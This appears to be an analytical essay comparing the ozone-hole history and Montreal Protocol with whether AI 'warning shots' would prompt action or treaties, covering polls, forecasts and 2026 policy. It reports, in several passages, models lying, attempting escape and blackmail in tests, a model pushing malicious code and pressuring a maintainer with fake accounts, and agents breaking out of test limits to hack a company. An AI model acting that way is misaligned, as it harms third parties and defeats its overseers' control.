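Katja Grace (2021), writing for AI Impacts, agreed with about half of the essay but not with its account of alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants who sat with calm actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was also ringing. Grace thinks real alarms mostly help in other ways. They wake sleeping people, they carry the authority of a school or employer that will be annoyed if anyone stays inside, and they let nervous people give a reason for leaving other than their own fear.

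On this view, people rarely wait for one decisive signal. If there may be a fire, someone mentions smelling smoke, someone else goes to look, and concern rises or falls as they compare impressions. Each person who speaks up makes it less awkward for the next. Grace thinks society handles larger risks in much the same way, and gives ozone as an example. She suggests that the closest thing to an alarm was a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which found strong evidence that CFCs deplete ozone. Several countries then restricted the chemicals.

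Grace based this on a quick look at Wikipedia and did not discuss the 1985 discovery. The early history supports her, since the first spray-can bans came before anyone had measured any ozone loss. But evidence can also grow more reassuring, as it did in the early 1980s, and governments agreed to a full phase-out only after new observations.

One reader objected that Grace had strengthened Yudkowsky's case. The reader argued that if most risks come without a natural alarm, most also lack a way to create common knowledge, so people will respond badly, as with Covid-19, the Chernobyl accident and global warming. These are fair examples of failure, but they do not show that an alarm was missing. Chernobyl's operators, for instance, were not waiting for the public to agree about reactor safety. The ozone case suggests a more limited objection, since countries took only partial measures without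 an alarm and adopted strict ones later.

Partial measures were tolerable for ozone because the damage was slow and the layer could recover. Grace does not assume the same of AI. In a footnote, she says she is more worried about AI than most people and suspects that society's coordinated response will come too late. She and Yudkowsky therefore disagree more about how people come to act than about whether they will act in time.

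### Whether the ozone hole was a fire alarm

By Yudkowsky's definition, the ozone hole was a fire alarm if its discovery made it common knowledge that acting against CFCs was acceptable. The historical record doesn't show common knowledge directly, so the best available evidence is whether people changed what they were willing to say and do in public.

Before May 1985, the ozone researchers were rather like the students in the smoke. Several teams had strangely low readings, and some people suspected the instruments. The comparison is loose because the students could see one another, while the teams mostly could not see each other's readings and so lacked information more than courage.

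After *Nature* published the Halley paper, anyone in the field could cite low Antarctic ozone as a shared fact without first having to defend an instrument. But the paper did not establish the cause or what governments should do.

NASA's satellite picture reached a far larger audience when the *New York Times* printed it in November 1985. It probably made the hole common knowledge among newspaper readers and politicians. No agreement on action followed, and the Rome workshop six months later went badly. The picture's effect on the American industry alliance fits Grace's account better than Yudkowsky's. When the alliance accepted a global limit in September 1986, its chairman could cite the hole as a reason that did not depend on his own judgement.

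The Ozone Trends Panel's findings of March 1988 came closest to an alarm that everyone recognised. Because the manufacturers' association had taken part in the panel, a company could no longer suppose that its rivals doubted the link between CFCs and ozone loss. DuPont endorsed a phase-out that month, but many other companies and the European Community were slower to do so. The panel gave scientists, officials and large producers something like common knowledge of the cause, but they agreed on the remedy only later.

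People also created this alarm deliberately, since Watson chose a broad panel to win over doubtful governments. Grace likewise points out that people had to install fire alarms and teach everyone what the noise means. She suggests doing the same for AI by choosing measurable thresholds in advance and getting respected institutions to agree on the precautions each should trigger. Yudkowsky's argument that no natural event will be clear enough does not rule this out, though critics could still dispute the thresholds.

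### Whether a dangerous AI would give any warning

An accident that showed AI to be dangerous would resemble the ozone hole more closely than a sign that AGI was near would. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares considered this possibility in August 2025 in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would not act so clumsily that people could stop it. They think any disaster that humanity survives would almost certainly come from a weaker system, and people could then explain it without reference to superintelligence.

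If a terrorist used AI to design a biological weapon, AI companies might argue that the attack was a reason to build more capable AI. They might say that the world now needs better AI to defend against pandemics or, if the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, that a smarter model would have seen through the trick.

Yudkowsky and Soares think people have already begun, on a small scale, to get used to warning signs from AI. They recall that around 2010 some people expected the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its makers or tried to escape. By 2025, researchers had seen models do both in tests, and others attempt blackmail. The response was "more or less, a collective shrug". The models did these things only some of the time, in artificial scenarios, and may have been playing a role. Slightly worse behaviour later would no longer be news.

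The ozone hole was harder to explain away once scientists understood it. The chemicals that caused it also threatened the ozone layer elsewhere, so explaining the Antarctic loss gave scientists evidence about the larger danger. A chatbot that blackmails a fictional executive is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do. But the warning signs of ozone loss did not build steadily either, since chlorine over Antarctica roughly tripled before it had any visible effect.

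The claim that superintelligence gives no warning is close to true by definition, because no one will see a failed attempt by a system that is sure to succeed. A warning could come from an earlier period, if there is one, in which AI is capable enough to attempt serious harm on its own but still weak enough to fail. Yudkowsky and Soares do not show that there will be no such period. They write that it is not "an easy call" whether major alarming events will come, and they claim more firmly that such events help only people who have already prepared.

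### Forecasts and public concern in 2026

In 2017 Yudkowsky described one way the last years before AGI might go. AI would begin solving deep problems at an increasing pace, and even people who considered themselves sceptics would start saying that AGI might be only 15 years away. He called the scenario implausibly specific, but the autumn of 2026 looked much like it.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) describes a change of mind over three months. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but by November expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Mathematics was a major reason. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems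 that each carry a million-dollar reward. Patel also cited evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research.

This is how Grace expects opinion to change. Public evidence accumulated, and a well-known person risked some embarrassment by announcing a new view. Others have gone further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, estimates a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. Christiano wants a pause in the development of frontier AI algorithms.

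But the mathematical results did not produce agreement. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) first takes up a comment from a reader who uses AI at work every day and told Patel that "this is not what I am seeing at all". Yudkowsky predicted almost exactly this reaction from people who judge progress by their own jobs. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarizes a debate in which Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. They agreed that either probability was high enough to need a serious plan, so people who disagree about dates can still agree on action.

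The public is worried too. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and finds more negative than positive views of AI in all of them. It also cites a September poll in which 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (38% "very" and 35% "somewhat"). In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) put the share who hold that view at 64%.

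These figures count against part of Yudkowsky's forecast. He expected any general panic to focus on fairly trivial dangers, and human extinction is not trivial. It also seems unlikely that worrying about AI is still very embarrassing in the United States, since most people will admit to it. But *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll report that gave the 73% figure, found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. People who were asked about human survival also might not have raised that danger themselves.

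A poll records what people tell an interviewer, so it is more like asking each student privately about the smoke than watching who leaves the room. For worry about AI to be common knowledge, people must also know that their neighbours are worried. Publishing the polls helps with that, but people may still disagree about how serious the danger is. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September survey in which 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, against 29% of Republicans. Grace warns that a worry identified with one political side spreads easily within that side but may never reach everyone.

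No single event seems to explain the concern. Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who said so rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, when ChatGPT was becoming widely known, and it was 52% again in June 2026. It barely changed during three years of rapid progress and many reports of misbehaving models, although the latest survey came before the autumn's mathematical results.

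Support for action is already broad. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Whether gradually growing concern is enough depends on how much time remains. Countries agreed to phase out CFCs fully 16 years after Molina and Rowland's warning. Discussion of AI's dangers is already well under way, and Erdil's median date would leave almost 16 more years, but Patel's would leave only about four.

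## Whether an AI warning shot would lead to an international agreement

Writers on AI often tell the ozone story as a shock followed by a treaty. AI Impacts credits the discovery of the ozone hole with leading to the Vienna Convention, but the convention came before the discovery. AI Impacts also describes the Montreal Protocol as a plan to phase out CFCs, although the original 1987 agreement only called for halving their use.

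The summary of *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), a Center for Humane Technology podcast episode with Susan Solomon, wrongly states that "all 198 UN member nations" came together in Montreal two years after the discovery. The UN had 159 members in 1987 and has 193 now. The treaty has 198 parties today, including the European Union, but only about two dozen governments signed it on the first day. According to Benedick, it took until about 1992 for more than 100 countries to ratify it. A correction below the summary repeats the mistake by changing the host's figure of 190 signatories to 198.

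These errors all exaggerate the shock's effect by attributing to it a treaty that came earlier, a phase-out that came later, and the support of governments that joined over the following decades.

### When a shock leads to an agreement

The political scientist John Kingdon argued that major policy change happens in a "policy window", a short period when a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. A shock usually only gets the problem recognised. Someone still has to connect the problem to a solution and to the politics before attention fades. Kingdon called people who do this policy entrepreneurs.

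The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 arguably created an opportunity for an international agreement on AI. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and several governments then set up institutes to test advanced AI. But the international summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 produced only a non-binding declaration.

Kingdon's theory is hard to test, because the clearest sign of an open window is that a policy went through it. Some writers on AI governance have tried to be more specific by comparing past crises. They name five conditions that make an international agreement more likely:

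- An existing institution can bring governments together and draft a treaty.
- The cause of the harm is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- The main governments and industries have reasons to cooperate.
- A workable solution is available.

Possible precedents include two nuclear accidents and a pandemic. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 did too little harm to measure. American regulators tightened their rules, but no treaty followed. The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 spread fallout across Europe. Within five months, governments had adopted two conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to which the Soviet Union already belonged. After COVID-19, governments negotiated for more than three years before adopting a pandemic agreement in 2025. The United States stayed out, and the agreement gives nobody direct power to enforce it.

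These cases support some of the conditions better than others. Clear attribution has weak support, since the cause of the Three Mile Island accident was known and the origin of COVID-19 is still disputed. An existing institution may help, but it is not enough. The IAEA already existed at the time of Three Mile Island in 1979 and the Fukushima accident in 2011, and Fukushima led only to a non-binding action plan. Harm across borders fits the cases best, but there are too few of them to establish a rule.

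The agreements also differed in what they required of governments. The Chernobyl conventions covered reporting accidents and helping affected countries, and did not limit nuclear power. The Montreal Protocol restricted what an industry could make and sell, which is closer to what many people who hope for an AI warning shot want.

### How the ozone case meets the conditions

In September 1987 the ozone negotiators clearly met the first condition. The UN Environment Programme had run the talks for years, and the Vienna meeting had set a target date.

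Governments signed the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still arguing about the cause of the hole. Benedick recalls that the models predicted no global ozone loss for at least twenty years at existing emissions, and the few measurements of ultraviolet light at the ground even showed a decrease. That governments signed anyway counts against treating clear attribution as a requirement for an agreement. A credible theory linking CFCs to future harm may have been enough for them, but that is a much lower standard than unambiguous evidence of cause. Attribution does more to explain the later phase-out, which gained support after the Ozone Trends Panel blamed CFCs in 1988.

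Everyone lives under the same ozone layer, so each country could expect to be harmed by the others' emissions, but nobody had yet measured that harm. Some governments did not regard the problem as theirs. An Indian diplomat told Benedick early in the talks that it was a "rich man's problem" and needed a "rich man's solution".

Political alignment came late, after trade threats and concessions, so it was partly a result of the talks. It therefore fits poorly on a list of preconditions.

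According to the list's point on solutions, DuPont had already developed profitable substitutes, which turned it from an opponent of regulation into a supporter. The dates do not support this, since DuPont resumed its research only in 1986. Benedick told the Senate that the 1987 targets were "initially beyond the reach of best-available technologies" and that the race for substitutes followed the signing. He was describing the whole industry, so DuPont may have been ahead of the rest, but that would not mean it had a profitable product.

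Cheap substitutes for CFCs in spray cans existed before the Montreal Protocol, but for many other uses the treaty came first and created a market for substitutes. Four months after it was signed, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for CFC substitutes in Washington.

The best-known success fully met only one of the five conditions and partly met the other four, so an AI agreement might not need to meet all five either.

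### How AI meets them

| Condition | Ozone, September 1987 | AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | Yes, with a target date for a treaty | Testing institutes and summits, but no treaty talks with a deadline |
| Clear attribution | A credible theory, but a disputed cause for the hole | Clear when developers report an incident, doubtful for a pandemic |
| Harm across borders | Expected | Expected |
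| Political alignment | Reached late, through bargaining | Weak |
| Available solution | Ready for spray cans, under development for other uses | Proposed rules for testing and reporting, but no substitute product |

Politics looks like the biggest obstacle to an AI agreement. In 1986 the United States, home to the largest CFC producer, was pressing other countries for deep cuts. In November 2026 the American president rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). US opposition matters more than that of most countries because many of the leading AI companies are based there.

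The industries also differ. CFCs were a tiny part of Hoechst's business, and a producer that gave them up could hope to sell its customers a substitute. A company whose main business is advanced AI has no such substitute. Rules on testing or reporting would cost it less than a cap on capability, so they seem easier to agree on.

The five conditions also omit a problem the ozone negotiators never had. A 2026 essay, *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, argues that a shock must create hostility to further AI development, and that many AI disasters would do the opposite. Yudkowsky and Soares had already said this of an AI-designed bioweapon, and the essay adds that investigators might never trace a pandemic to AI. A cyberattack on power or water supplies would be easier to connect to AI, but governments would probably respond by buying AI for defence, and a startling new weapon would make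 other armies want one.

The essay argues for an immediate halt to advancing general AI, a position that is easier to defend if waiting is unwise. Its point about backlash is still good. Nobody could have proposed making more CFCs to protect people from the ozone hole, whereas more AI will often be a plausible remedy for harm done with AI.

### The precedent of risky virus research

Pessimists most often cite COVID-19 as a precedent. In early 2021 Nate Soares was telling people worried about AI to practise on pandemic policy by seeking a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more lethal or contagious to study them. The pandemic had killed millions, many people suspected a laboratory leak, and few researchers did this kind of work. Soares reasoned that if governments could not agree on a ban even then, they would not agree on AI, where far more money is at stake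 and the danger is harder to explain.

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) concluded that the test had failed. As of October 2022, governments were nowhere near a global ban, and the American government was still funding the research. Soares considered the objection that the advisers who worried about pandemics were too junior to be heard and would have more influence in twenty years. He had some sympathy for it but doubted that sensible advisers make much difference.

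Soares and Yudkowsky returned to the example in 2025, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They wrote that the research continued "largely unfettered" around the world and might now be harder to restrict because it had become a partisan issue. In a note, they added that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it with public money. AI Impacts also records "no significant policy changes" after the pandemic, but it cites Soares's post, so its entry is not independent support.

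Readers objected that one failure proves little. A reply under Soares's post listed cases in which governments did act on a threat, sometimes before any harm occurred:

- the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001;
- the repair of computer systems before the year 2000;
- the American programme to secure former Soviet weapons;
- the tracking of asteroids.

Another reader, who had worked on pandemic policy in Britain, had found that policy fairly easy to influence. Soares's defenders answered that controlling AI is harder than anything on the list, so governments would have to do better than they ever have.

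The COVID-19 case also supports a narrower conclusion than the one Soares draws. The pandemic did lead to an international agreement, though a weak one that did not ban the research he cared about. Uncertainty about the virus's origin cannot fully explain this, since governments limited CFCs while the cause of the ozone hole was uncertain. But the ozone negotiators had a draft treaty and a deadline for finishing it. Soares's example therefore seems to be better evidence that shocks achieve little without preparation than that they always achieve little.

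He and Yudkowsky accept something close to this. They point out that after the attacks of September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Politicians who were ready might likewise use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence.

AI Impacts rates mad cow disease as barely relevant to genetically modified crops, yet opposition to the crops rose sharply in many European countries after 1996. Campaigners persuaded supermarkets to stop selling them, and national bans amounted to a de facto moratorium in the EU.

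Both examples suggest that prepared advocates can use even a poorly matched shock, and that the outcome depends on who has prepared. AI companies and armed forces can prepare just as safety campaigners can. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that almost nobody is planning for such an event, especially an ambiguous one.

### How much time a late signal would leave

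A shock also has to come early enough. Benedick argues that the chlorine threshold over Antarctica shows that nature does not always give an early warning. Ozone measurements alone would have shown nothing wrong until chlorine had passed two parts per billion.

According to Benedick's figures, by the early 1970s atmospheric chlorine had already reached the level that later became the target for recovery. Farman's team reported the ozone hole in 1985, more than a decade later, when emissions were still pushing chlorine higher.

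The delay was tolerable because the ozone layer could still recover. Benedick told the Senate in 2005 that it was slowly beginning to do so.

Harm from AI may be harder to reverse than damage to the ozone layer. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that other people have downloaded. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, calls for stronger safeguards before such an "irreversible release". If a superintelligent system escaped human control, recovery might be impossible.

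AI is also changing much faster than the atmosphere did. Britain's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that the length of cyber tasks that leading models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were ahead of that trend. If task length kept doubling every five months, it would grow almost fifty-fold in 28 months, the time between the Halley paper and the Montreal Protocol. Between the paper and the protocol, chlorine probably rose by about 6%, judging from Benedick's figures. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because task length does not measure danger, but AI could change much more than the atmosphere did during a negotiation of the same length.

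Nobody knows whether AI has a threshold like chlorine's. Some evidence also suggests that its warnings could come earlier. The ozone hole was already the size of a continent when scientists noticed it, while AI systems have begun to act against their operators' intentions without yet doing comparable harm.

### What governments did in 2026

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that models had acted against real people outside one of its cybersecurity tests. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most serious case, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no real-world harm. The same month, OpenAI agents broke out of their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a company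 that hosts AI models.

These incidents were easy to attribute because the organisations running the models reported them. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the government on 4 September whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), also asked about reporting requirements and whether ministers were considering new laws.

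Narayan's statement came three days later. It described £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one to respond to incidents involving AI agents. It also promised further security guidance and a national system of AI-enabled cyber defence. Some of this may have been planned before July. The statement announced no treaty and no law on advanced AI. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* would lead one to expect the emphasis on AI for defence.

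Narayan said the incidents happened in test or development environments, some of them misconfigured, and that existing best practice would "almost certainly" have prevented them. He also said that every organisation affected had met the security standards in its jurisdiction. If both statements are true, those standards fall short of best practice, which would be an argument for stricter rules. He said the government would consider such rules through its existing cybersecurity framework.

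The essayist Gwern, quoted in a reader's comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, wrote in 2023 that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". The British response supports this. Ministers treated the incidents mainly as failures of containment, while *Guardrails for growth* concluded from similar events that Britain needed legislation, including mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous systems. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also pointed out that most of the companies making the most advanced models are in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law.

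Concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the September meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. But *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) notes that the meeting produced nothing binding and that Trump intended to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is".

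The agreements reported in November did not limit AI development either. The United States and eight partners made a pact to protect AI technology and supply chains from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side explained how this would work.

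The incident channel is more like the Chernobyl notification convention than the Montreal Protocol, though it lacks the convention's legal force. It is also unclear how much the July incidents contributed to the channel, since governments were worried about AI's rapid progress anyway.

By early December, little more than four months had passed since the incidents. The Chernobyl conventions came five months after the accident and the Montreal Protocol 28 months after the Halley paper, so it is too early to conclude that the events of 2026 will not lead to an agreement. But four months after the Halley paper, the ozone negotiators were already aiming to agree a treaty in 1987. There is no such target date for an AI treaty, though a British committee has requested evidence on a global AI safety convention and hopes to see one in 2027, when Britain holds the G20 presidency.
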